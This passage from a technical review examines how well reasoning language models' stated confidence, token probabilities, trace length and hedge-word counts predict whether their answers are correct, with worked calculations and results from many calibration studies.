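Reasoning also improved the answers, which complicates the comparison. Questions that only required recalling a fact give a cleaner test, because about 220 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy on them only from 51% to 53%. The confidence still became more informative, with AUROC rising from 0.66 to 0.84.

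Podolak and Verma then gave the reasoning, without the final answer or confidence, to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and used its uncertainty about what R1 would answer as a score. After about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this score did almost as well as R1's own stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851. But the two scores had a correlation of only 0.57, so they must often have differed on individual answers. The study covers just one model, R1, which may do unusually badly when prevented from reasoning. Even so, Kumaran's models, which normally answer without reasoning, did little better than R1 without reasoning.

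If the confidence comes from the reasoning trace, particular words in the trace might raise or lower it. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) looked for such words in seven models in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*. They mainly measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option's token, not as a stated number. When they checked with generated confidences, they found many of the same phrases. Oddly, "maybe" and "perhaps" tended to go with higher confidence, while phrases about checking for mistakes went with lower confidence.

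The researchers then told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. In Qwen2.5, ECE fell from 0.329 to 0.205 and AUROC rose from 0.587 to 0.777. But accuracy also rose, from 27% to 50%, so the instruction changed much more than the model's tone. In five of the seven models, ECE also fell when the researchers encouraged the same phrases. The phrases are probably not the cause if using them and avoiding them both help. The extra instruction itself may have had an effect.

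Studies disagree more directly about whether reasoning improves calibration. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models' confidence became more accurate as their reasoning went on, while models without reasoning training did not show this trend. When they removed parts of the reasoning, they found that exploring alternatives and backtracking mattered most. Prompting ordinary models with examples of this slow style of reasoning brought similar gains.

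Mei and colleagues found nearly the opposite. When they ran reasoning models at low, medium and high effort, more reasoning made the models more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong.

Podolak and Verma's improvement, like much of Yoon's, comes from comparing some reasoning with little or none, while Mei's comparison starts with models that already reason and has them reason more. The first few hundred tokens could introduce real alternatives, while thousands more could add arguments for the answer the model was already likely to give. This is a guess, because no experiment here follows the same model over the whole range with both AUROC and ECE. For a developer, a higher effort setting is not a reliable fix for overconfidence, and a threshold chosen at one setting needs to be checked at another.

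Reasoning training can make stated confidence worse. When Devic and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, its average AUROC for verbalized confidence fell from 61.8 to 55.9 out of 100. However, the larger reasoning models in the same study did better on average than an ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

Better prompts may not fix verbalized confidence in reasoning models either. Mei and colleagues found that prompt engineering helped these models much less than it helps ordinary ones. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) studied the related question of whether the decisiveness of the language in a reasoning trace matches the model's internal confidence. Prompts that had improved this match in ordinary models largely failed to do so in reasoning models.

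### Asking more than once

Several methods try to correct overconfidence by making additional requests. Mei and colleagues had a model read the reasoning behind an answer, look for flaws and give a new confidence. In their example, the model lowered its confidence in a wrong date from 75% to 20% after finding that the reasoning relied on guesswork. This review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It takes only one more request but requires access to the reasoning, which the leading providers now return only as a summary.

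SteerConf, the method of Zhou and colleagues, asks the same question with five prompts, from "very cautious" to "very confident". *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reproduces the wording. The cautious prompt tells the model to "avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence", and the confident one to "avoid giving a right answer with low confidence". A confidence that stays high under all five is more believable than one that collapses when the prompt urges caution. The final score is

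score = mean confidence × share of the most common answer × 1 ÷ (1 + standard deviation ÷ mean confidence)

Suppose the five confidences are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and four of the five answers agree. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.179, so the last factor is 0.817. The score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.817, or 0.52. If all five answers agreed and each had a confidence of 0.8, the score would be 0.8.

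Neither of the last two factors can exceed 1, so SteerConf can only lower the average confidence. That suits overconfident models but would hurt a cautious one. The largest gains that Zhou and colleagues highlight are a 39.8% cut in ECE for GPT-3.5 on school mathematics and a 43.3% rise in AUROC for GPT-4 on counting objects. Both models are now several generations old. The method requires five full answers per question, including five rounds of reasoning if the model reasons.

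Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, ask the model about rival answers. They suspect that a model with little information about a subject will accept almost any claim in the prompt. A model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990, even though the probabilities of two incompatible claims can't add up to more than 100%.

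Their method, DiNCo, has the model produce rival answers and rate each one in a separate request, so that it can't adjust the ratings to fit together. DiNCo then divides the main answer's confidence by the total for all the answers. With the two birth years, 0.6 becomes 0.6 ÷ 1.2, or 0.5. A third year at 0.6 would lower it to 0.33. If the total is below 1, the confidence is unchanged. A small language model compares the claims and gives less weight to rivals that repeat each other or don't contradict the main answer. Finally, the method averages the result with the share of answers that match the main one when the model is asked the question repeatedly.

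In a test with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, the total confidence over ten candidates tended to be higher when the model's answer was wrong, as the explanation predicts. Dividing by the total also separated answers that had tied at the maximum confidence. Before the division, 24% of the wrong answers had the maximum confidence, so no threshold could reject them without rejecting every answer. The raw scores came from the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No" when the model judged an answer, and few commercial models now provide token probabilities. If a provider returns only text, DiNCo has to use stated percentages and ask the model to list rival answers.

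DiNCo lowered ECE by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA, a harder set of short factual questions, compared with the best alternative in each case. With ten calls to the model, it did better than measuring agreement among 100 repeated answers. It still takes ten times as many calls as asking for a single number, and it needs rival answers that are short and clearly incompatible, which are easy to create for a date of birth. For longer texts, Wang and Stengel-Eskin first split the answer into separate claims and create rivals for each.

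## What does the probability of an answer's tokens tell about its correctness?

The model computes token probabilities as it writes the answer, so they require no extra prompting or requests. Verbalized confidence requires a prompt that asks for it, and most ways of improving it require more requests. Token probabilities also vary continuously, so a developer can set a threshold almost anywhere, while stated confidences cluster at a few round numbers.

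For short answers without reasoning, token probabilities separate correct answers from incorrect ones fairly well. Kumaran scored four models' multiple-choice answers by the probability of the chosen option's letter, rescaled using separate questions. AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated in phrases. Kumaran then predicted correctness from the letter's probability and two kinds of stated confidence. The probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what the three measures explained together, while stated confidence typically added about 2%.

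The probability is harder to interpret when the answer is a sentence or longer, and harder still when the model reasons first.

### From token probabilities to a score

Sequence probability follows from the chain rule of probability, with each token's probability taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. For an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

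The rule is exact and doesn't assume that the tokens are independent, because each factor is conditioned on the earlier tokens. If the model samples at temperature 1, P(y | x) is how often it would write exactly this text, and the formula has no term for whether the text is true.

Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95.

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
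| Sequence probability | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 | 0.684 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −0.1054 − 0.2231 − 0.0513 | −0.3798 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.3798 ÷ 3 | −0.1266 |
| Per-token geometric mean | Cube root of 0.684 | 0.881 |
| Lowest token | Smallest of the three | 0.80 |

The first two scores always rank answers in the same order, and so do the mean log-probability and the geometric mean. The choice is therefore between summing and averaging the log-probabilities, which can rank answers differently only when their lengths differ. A ten-token answer with every token at 0.93 has a sequence probability of 0.484, lower than that of the three-token answer, but its geometric mean of 0.93 is higher.

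A mean can hide a single low-probability token. If a year in a twenty-token sentence has a probability of 0.3 and every other token has 0.99, the geometric mean is still 0.93. The lowest token probability is 0.3, which is more useful if the answer's correctness depends on the year. But the least likely token may also be an unusual word choice that doesn't affect correctness. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) avoids this problem in mathematical solutions by looking only at the numbers the model computes and taking the highest entropy among them.

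Entropy depends on the whole distribution at a position, not just the chosen token. If a token has a probability of 0.8 and a single alternative has the other 0.2, the entropy is 0.50. If twenty alternatives share the 0.2 equally, the entropy is 1.10, although the chosen token is just as likely. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) uses another variant, the geometric mean of the most likely token's probability at each step, whether or not the model picked that token. With random sampling, this mean can be high even if the text contains several unlikely tokens.

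The user must also decide which tokens to include. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) uses windows at the start or end of a response, defined by a number of tokens or a share of the total. Averaging over all tokens can hide the uncertainty in the answer itself. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, studied written-out solutions that averaged 602 tokens. Mean entropy over the whole text differed from the mean over the non-answer tokens by only 0.0005 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), but from the entropy of the answer token by 0.1695 nats. Bahuguna concludes that the overall average mostly measures fluency.

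### One meaning in several wordings

Sequence probability is the probability of one particular wording, but a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model would answer "Paris" with a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" with 0.2. It names Paris 90% of the time, but its most likely wording scores only 0.4. On another question, a wrong answer with only one natural wording might score 0.6 and rank above "Paris".

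Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer would solve this, but nobody can list them all. The grouping method of Farquhar and colleagues estimates the total for each meaning by running the model several times. Requesting an option letter or a bare number needs less computation and gives each answer one accepted form, but it means changing the prompt, which token probabilities otherwise don't require.

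### Length bias

An answer's sequence probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with each token. A short answer can therefore score higher than a long one whose tokens were each more probable. Three tokens at 0.8 each give 0.51, while a hundred at 0.99 give 0.37.

Taking the mean per token, which should remove this bias, can reverse it. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) fitted straight lines to uncertainty scores against output length for translations, summaries and school mathematics. The table gives some of the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B. A positive slope in the three uncertainty columns means longer outputs appeared less certain.

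| Task | Negative sum of log-probabilities | Negative mean log-probability | Mean token entropy | Output quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation (WMT14) | +0.445 | −0.076 | −0.113 | −0.027, not significant |
| News summaries (XSum) | +0.142 | −0.261 | −0.283 | +0.062 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +0.418 | −0.109 | −0.098 | −0.277 |

In mathematics, longer solutions were wrong more often, yet both per-token scores made them look more certain. This is probably because long solutions repeat numbers and phrases from earlier lines, and these predictable tokens raise the average.

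Vashurin and colleagues correct the bias by fitting a line to a set of outputs, then subtracting the uncertainty it predicts for an answer's length:

corrected uncertainty = uncertainty − (slope × length + intercept)

Suppose the typical uncertainty is 12 for a 100-token answer and 24 for a 200-token answer. A 100-token answer with an uncertainty of 14 is 2 above what is typical for its length, and a 200-token answer with an uncertainty of 20 is 4 below. The longer answer has the higher raw uncertainty, but it ranks as more certain after correcting for length.

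This version needs no labels and suits translation, where length barely predicts quality. When length predicts quality, as in mathematics, removing its whole effect would discard useful information. For those tasks, the researchers use some graded outputs to fit a second line that predicts measured quality from length, then use it to restore the part of length's effect that reflects quality.

Vashurin and colleagues judged the results with a ratio that is 0 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. On Finnish–English translation with Llama, correcting the sum raised the ratio from 0.19 to 0.47. On mathematics, correcting the mean raised it from 0.30 to 0.38 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.36 for Gemma 2 9B. Correcting the sum on mathematics raised it only from 0.32 to 0.33 for Llama, probably because the uncorrected sum already ranked long solutions low and many of those were wrong. The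 models were base versions without chat training, and they warn that a straight line may not fit multi-step reasoning.

A grader biased by answer length can hide the same bias in a confidence score. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) describes work by Santilli and colleagues (2025) in which token count alone looked like a competitive confidence score when the grader measured word overlap with a reference answer, but ranked last when the grading didn't depend on length. Length bias in the grader can therefore distort a comparison of summed and mean token log-probabilities on free-text answers, so it's worth checking for first.

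### When a reasoning trace comes before the answer

A reasoning model often reaches its answer partway through the trace and repeats it at the end. *TERMINATOR* (2026) lined up traces at the point where the final answer first appeared and averaged the model's token confidence around it. Confidence rose sharply at that point and showed no consistent pattern elsewhere. By the time the model writes its final answer, the trace almost entirely determines the token, so a high probability mostly shows that the model has committed to an answer, whether or not it is correct.

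Bahuguna measured how firm this commitment can be in Qwen2.5-7B, a model without reasoning training that wrote out its reasoning before choosing an option. The model answered 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times each. The margin for each answer was the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the most likely alternative. Even answers that disagreed with the model's own most common answer had a median margin of at least 20.4 nats, which makes the chosen letter over 700 million times as likely as the alternative. The model could therefore choose B in one run and C in the next, and give the chosen letter a probability of almost 1 both times. Rounded to eight decimal places, both probabilities would be 1, so the continuous score would still produce ties.

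The margin was still slightly informative across questions. Margins above 10 nats were 5.9 percentage points more common among right answers than among wrong ones. Among answers to the same question, the difference was −1.4 points, with an interval that included zero. The margin might therefore help slightly in finding questions the model tends to get wrong, but not in choosing between its answers to one question.

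One way to avoid the saturation is to read the probability before the model finishes reasoning. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) cut Gemini Flash 3's reasoning at 90% of its length and asked the model to answer from what it had written so far. The option probabilities then took graded values, and accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full trace. The method requires access to the trace and the token probabilities, which in practice usually means a self-hosted model. It also requires a second request, so it loses the advantage of a single pass.

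Althoubi tested whether reasoning changes the relationship between answer probability and correctness. Qwen3 models can answer with reasoning on or off using the same parameters, so differences in training can't explain the result. For each setting, Althoubi fitted a weighted combination of six scores to predict correctness on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems: the answer's log-probability, a probe, answer-token entropy, length, a hedge count and agreement among eight answers. The table gives the weight on log-probability. A positive weight means that a higher log-probability raises the predicted chance of a right answer when the other scores stay the same.

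| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.129 | −0.176 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.080 | −0.379 |

In the 8B model, the sign of the weight reversed. In the 32B model, the weight was negative with reasoning off and more negative with it on. Two Olmo 3 reasoning models also had negative weights, while two Gemma 3 models without reasoning had positive ones. Althoubi's explanation is that the log-probability reflects how firmly the model committed to its answer in the reasoning trace, and that firm commitment is a bad sign on problems the model gets wrong.

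Althoubi describes the 8B result as higher confidence predicting a wrong answer, but log-probability's negative weight alone doesn't show that. Log-probability probably overlaps with agreement, which had a weight of +1.018 in the same fit. A score that overlaps with a stronger one can get a negative weight even if it ranks answers better than chance by itself. The evidence is also limited, because the 8B model with reasoning on got only about 170 of its 4,000 answers wrong, and the weights come from single fits without confidence intervals.

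How well log-probability ranks answers also depends on the benchmark. In six of the eight model settings, it ranked them better on the four other benchmarks than on MATH-500. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, the AUROC of log-probability was 0.141 higher on those four than on MATH-500. A negative weight fitted on MATH-500 could therefore be wrong for other questions.

Answer-token entropy was even less stable. With lower entropy read as more confident, its AUROC for Olmo-3-Think-32B was 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. A developer who saw only the MATH-500 result might reverse the score, which would raise the AUROC there to 0.611 but lower it to 0.197 on AIME, ranking wrong answers above right ones about 80% of the time. Before using the probability of a reasoning model's final answer, a developer should check its direction on labelled questions like those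 the system will face, with the same model and reasoning setting.

### Following uncertainty along the trace

If the answer token comes too late to show doubt, the tokens before it may be more useful. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) calculated three measures at each token of a reasoning trace: the entropy, the variance p(1 − p) for a token of probability p, and an estimate of how much the prediction would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. They calculated each measure for both the next token and the eventual answer, which gave six series. They summarized each series by its early, middle and late averages, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. They then trained a logistic regression to predict correctness from these 30 numbers.

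The comparison was with Self-Certainty, a single number that measures how far the model's token distributions are from uniform. The table gives AUROC on school mathematics and on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems.

| Model | Mathematics, profile | Mathematics, single number | Logic, profile | Logic, single number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
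| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The profile helped ordinary models most. For the two reasoning models, in the last two rows, the gain on mathematics was 0.083 for one and zero for the other. Part of the advantage must come from training, since the regression learned from labelled traces of the same model and dataset, while Self-Certainty used no labels.

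Uncertainty generally fell more steeply in correct traces. The first 300 tokens gave an AUROC of up to 0.801 on mathematics, so a system might abandon a bad trace early. But 300 tokens may be most of an ordinary model's short solution and only a small part of a long reasoning trace. The full profile also takes a lot of computation, because the series for the eventual answer need an extra forward and backward pass at every token. Entropy or variance alone gave an AUROC of up to 0.78, and a self-hosted model can supply both for the next token without extra passes.

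In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to find patterns in token confidences that relate to correctness. Its input was only the sequence of confidences, without the question or the text. They define token confidence as the average negative log-probability of the 20 likeliest tokens at a position. A higher value means more certainty, not less, because when one token takes nearly all the probability, the other 19 have very little, and their negative logarithms are large.

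NeuralConf separated correct traces from incorrect ones better than the average confidence of the last tokens did, at every input length tested. Stretches near the end of the trace were generally the most informative. But when Liu and colleagues used NeuralConf's scores to weight votes among 128 traces per question, accuracy rose by less than one percentage point over a plain majority vote on each of three benchmarks, or one to two of the 300 test questions in each.

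*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) questions whether such scores measure anything beyond the length of the reasoning trace. It tests DeepConf, which averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each trace by its lowest average. When comparing traces for the same problem, DeepConf had AUROCs of 0.585 and 0.625 on two mathematics benchmarks, no better than trace length alone. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could explain, the AUROCs fell to 0.486 and 0.520, both indistinguishable from chance.

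The reason is partly statistical. Token confidence drifts slowly up and down, and a longer trace has more chances to drift low, so its minimum tends to be lower even if the model is no less certain on average. Mallappa checked this within individual traces. Extending the measured part from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens lowered the minimum by 0.74 on the harder benchmark. When Mallappa shuffled the same tokens, which removes the slow drifts but keeps every value, the same extension lowered the minimum by only 0.15.

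The study covers one 1.5-billion-parameter model, and only 31 problems on the harder benchmark had both right and wrong answers to compare. DeepConf's reported gains came from much larger models and harder problems. Still, Liu and colleagues used the same small model for their main results, and like Grünefeld and colleagues, they compared their methods mainly with other confidence scores. Comparing these methods with trace length would show how much of their advantage comes from the shape of the uncertainty.

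Mallappa did find a small difference that length didn't explain. Confidence varied more from token to token in wrong traces, and a score that measured this still had AUROCs of 0.554 and 0.549 after the length correction. Adding this score to trace length didn't improve the ranking. Confidence dipped further at words such as "Wait". On the harder benchmark, it fell about 1.3 standard deviations below the trace's average at these words and recovered over about 50 tokens. The dips had the same shape in right and wrong traces, but wrong traces had slightly more of these words per thousand tokens.

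## How is doubt counted in a reasoning trace?

In Mallappa's tests, trace length was as good as a score built from token probabilities at ranking answers, and the model's confidence dipped at words such as "Wait". A program can count tokens and words without access to probabilities. The methods below differ mainly in what they count: every token, tokens from an entropy-based list, words of doubt, or places where two models disagree.

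### Trace length

To score an answer by trace length, a program reads the number of reasoning tokens from the usage report and negates it, so that shorter traces score higher. If the report gives no count but the trace is available, the program can count the trace's tokens or characters, as long as it uses the same unit for every trace. Output limits need care because all traces that hit the limit get the same score.

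Asking for confidence in the prompt makes little difference to the AUROC of trace length. Devic and colleagues tested three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on two prompts, one asking for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the other asking only for an answer. The average AUROC of trace length over ten datasets was 0.738, 0.721 and 0.685 for the three models with the confidence request, and 0.735, 0.720 and 0.680 without it. Trace lengths from ordinary traffic should therefore be about as useful as those from prompts that ask for confidence.

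Trace lengths from different models shouldn't be ranked together, because some models write more than others. *U-Space* (2026) pooled traces from three models and found that this difference produced a second peak in the lengths on trivia questions. The median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the two groups' lengths overlapped substantially.

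### Forking tokens

Trace length counts every token equally, whether it is "maybe" or "the". Devic and colleagues also tried counting only forking tokens.

One method measures doubt by counting how many times any of 50 selected tokens appears in a trace. A higher count means less confidence. To select the tokens, researchers had a model answer each dataset's questions at temperature 1 and recorded the next-token entropy at every position, using only the 30 most likely tokens to save computation. They then averaged the entropies for each token over all its appearances. If "maybe" appeared three times, at positions with entropies of 1.6, 1.0 and 0.9, its average would be 1.17. They dropped tokens that appeared in fewer than 20 responses, since a rare token might just be the answer to one question, and kept the 50 with the highest averages.

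Building the list is the only step that needs token probabilities, and it happens once, offline. The list for Skywork-OR1 includes "Could", "Perhaps", "wait" and "maybe", but also "outline", "recap" and "People", so high-entropy words don't always express doubt. At many high-entropy positions, the model may have had several good ways to start a sentence.

Forking-token counts and trace length rank traces in much the same order. The median Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, was well above 0.8 across the ten datasets for both reasoning models tested, OpenThinker2 and Skywork-OR1. Average AUROC was also similar, at 0.738 for the count and 0.728 for length in OpenThinker2, and 0.699 and 0.693 in Skywork-OR1.

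Devic and colleagues also added the tokens to the list one at a time, starting with the highest entropy. AUROC rose fairly steadily until it roughly matched that of trace length. With OpenThinker2 on medical exam questions, the full list reached 0.789, compared with 0.795 for length, and the largest jumps came from adding "Another", "perhaps", "maybe", "considering" and "Therefore". They interpret the rise as a sign that high-entropy tokens are especially useful. But some of it would probably happen with any common words, because the count tracks trace length more closely as the list grows. Repeating the experiment with 50 random words of similar frequency would show how much the entropy ranking adds.

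Most of the predictive power comes from a few tokens. On trivia questions, six tokens chosen to maximize OpenThinker2's AUROC reached 0.825, compared with 0.808 for all 50. But selecting them required the correct answers, so the six would probably do less well on new questions.

Borrowing a word list from another model is risky. The published lists for Skywork-OR1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model from the same family, share only two of their 50 entries, "considering" and "sometimes", or six ignoring capitalization. A short list of common words may transfer better. Devic and colleagues counted only "maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or" in the traces of four reasoning models. With the prompt that asks for a confidence phrase, the average AUROC of this count was between 0.018 lower and 0.004 higher than that of trace length. They chose the words after seeing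 which tokens ranked answers best, so this test also slightly favors the list.

### Matching words of doubt

Small details of the matching code can change what a word count measures. As printed, the six-word search pattern requires a word boundary after each word but not before it, so the pattern for "or" also matches the end of "for" and "factor". Since "for" is common, part of the six-word score probably just measures length.

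*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses stricter rules to count hedges in models' explanations of moral judgments. It requires a word boundary on both sides of a marker, so "may" doesn't match inside "maybe", and it ignores a marker if "not", "never" or another negation appears in the three tokens before it.

In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of hedge markers in reasoning traces. They used DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both returned their full traces at the time. The models correctly answered about 70% of the mathematics problems in Omni-MATH, but about 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects.

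The first score was the share of sentences containing a word or phrase from a fixed list of hedging terms. Answers with more hedging were less often right, but the correlations were weak: −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude on Omni-MATH, and −0.10 and −0.04 on the harder benchmark. The list may partly explain this, since it included "would", "often", "rather" and "basically", which a model can easily use without expressing doubt about its answer.

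They then chose the words from the data, by comparing the accuracy of answers whose traces contained each sufficiently common word with the average accuracy. "Guess", "stuck" and "hard" were among the words most consistently associated with wrong answers. A simple rule, which marked an answer wrong if its trace contained any of the five worst words, had a Matthews correlation of 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect classification. A threshold on the models' stated confidence scored 0.065 and 0.085. Choosing the words requires answers already marked right or wrong, and these came from the same benchmarks, so the rule's advantage would probably shrink on new questions.

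Measuring doubt as a share of sentences keeps long traces from scoring high just because they contain more words. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) instead counted markers per 1,000 characters and also controlled for length. Hedges were denser in wrong traces than in correct ones on one of its two tasks, but on the other the difference could not be distinguished from zero.

### The hedge-to-verify ratio

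A model may express doubt, check its work and find that it was right. A plain count of hedges would still treat this trace as doubtful. SelfDoubt, the method of Pandey and colleagues, therefore counts words of checking as well:

hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges ÷ (verifications + 1)

A trace with 4 hedges and 1 verification gets 4 ÷ 2, or 2. With 7 verifications, the same 4 hedges give 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. A higher ratio means less confidence. The added 1 prevents division by zero, and any trace without hedges scores 0 however much checking it contains. (Such traces are right unusually often.)

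The ratio still depends on trace length, though less than a plain count does. If a trace with 4 hedges and 1 verification doubled in length and had 8 hedges and 2 verifications, its ratio would rise from 2 to 2.67.

The method needs a dictionary of hedges and one of verifications for each model. Pandey and colleagues started with seed words shared by all models. They asked four language models, five times each, for 50 words that a speaker uses when uncertain and 50 that go with testing an answer. They kept a word if at least three of the models each included it in at least three of their five lists. They then used an embedding model to turn each remaining word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept the ten words in each group closest to the group's average vector. The hedge seeds include "possibly", "maybe" and "seems", and the verification seeds include "check",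 "recheck" and "prove".

The next step adapts the dictionaries to one model. Pandey and colleagues took 90 of the model's traces, with no record of which answers were right, and collected every phrase of one to three words that appeared in at least nine of them. For each phrase, they computed a margin:

margin = similarity to the verification seeds − similarity to the hedge seeds

A phrase goes into the verification dictionary if its margin is above one threshold, and into the hedge dictionary if its margin is below minus the other. The rest are discarded as too ambiguous or irrelevant. Both thresholds differ between models:

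| Model | Hedge threshold | Verification threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Suppose a phrase has a similarity of 0.63 to the verification seeds and 0.50 to the hedge seeds. With a margin of 0.13, it would be in Claude's verification dictionary but not in Qwen3 4B's.

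Pandey and colleagues chose these thresholds by looking at the margins and judging which cutoffs kept sensible phrases, although they say the process needs no manual curation. The choice matters if the ratio is used alone. When they scaled all the thresholds by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, the ratio's AUROC varied by 12.6 percentage points. The full SelfDoubt score varied by only 2.5 points, but it adds verbalized confidence and so requires a change to the prompt.

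Ninety traces seem to be enough. Fifteen of Claude's traces yielded no usable markers. The ratio's AUROC for Claude was 0.671 with 30 traces, 0.751 with 60 and 0.756 with 90. Using more than 90 didn't help. The dictionaries also worked on new kinds of question. When Pandey and colleagues built them from a separate set of reasoning puzzles, the full score's AUROC fell by less than 0.01 for every model except Gemini, for which it fell by 0.04.

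For Claude, Grok and Gemini, these experiments used summaries written by the provider instead of full reasoning traces. The ratio had a mean AUROC of 0.729 on the summaries and 0.767 on the other models' full traces. Summarizing may not explain the gap, because the models also differ. The summaries clearly kept some useful signs of doubt, though Gemini's contained few usable phrases. A provider could also change its summarizer at any time, and the dictionaries would then probably need rebuilding.

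The ratio counts words, whether or not the model actually checks its answer. A model that habitually writes "let me verify" and then repeats its answer would get a lower ratio without being any more likely to be right. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but didn't test how such changes in style affect the ratio.

### Divergent tokens

*Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the places in a trace where two models make very different predictions about the next token. The idea came from an experiment with an older method, UQAC, which selects the tokens in a trace that seem most relevant to the answer and multiplies their probabilities. Li and colleagues kept the selected tokens but replaced each one's probability with the same constant. Calibration generally improved, although the score now depended only on how many tokens UQAC had selected. They concluded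 that a count might be enough and looked for a better set of tokens to count.

In their method, two models read the same finished trace. Neither writes anything new. At each position, both compute their probabilities for the next token, and the program measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q) ÷ 2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

P and Q are the two models' distributions, and H is entropy. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. One model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. The average of the two distributions is 0.5 and 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is 0.469 bits, so the divergence is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If both models gave 0.5 and 0.5, each would be as uncertain as possible, but the divergence would be 0. A divergent token is therefore different from a forking token, which depends on one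 model's uncertainty.

A position counts as divergent if its divergence is above a threshold. Li and colleagues set the threshold separately for each model family, using 100 mathematics problems. The thresholds are 0.50 for Qwen2.5, 0.60 for Qwen3 and 0.85 for Gemma 3, so the example above would count as divergent only for Qwen2.5.

There are two versions, which require different access to the model that wrote the trace. The first compares that model with a smaller one from the same family, so it needs the larger model's full next-token distributions, which in practice means hosting the model yourself. The second compares two outside models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a threshold of 0.70. It needs only the text of the trace, and Li and colleagues used it on DeepSeek-V3.2 without that model's probabilities. The user still has to run both outside models over every trace.

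One formula turns the count of divergent tokens into a confidence score. The score starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.09 for each divergent token, down to a minimum of 0.05 at ten. Four divergent tokens give 0.59. Every trace with ten or more gets 0.05, so the formula can't rank those traces against each other. A second formula raises the trace's average token probability to the power of the count plus four. With an average of 0.95, four divergent tokens give 0.95⁸, or 0.66, and twelve give 0.44. If the token probabilities of the model that wrote the trace are hidden, the average comes from the larger outside model.

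In the tests with the writer's probabilities, the first formula had an average ECE of 0.130, compared with 0.327 to 0.424 for standard scores based on all the token probabilities. But Li and colleagues measured ECE on samples they had balanced to have equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This penalizes high confidence even for a model that is usually right, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, which solved 72.2% of one competition's problems. A developer would need to check the formula's confidences against the model's usual mix of right and wrong answers before treating 0.59 as a 59% chance of being right.

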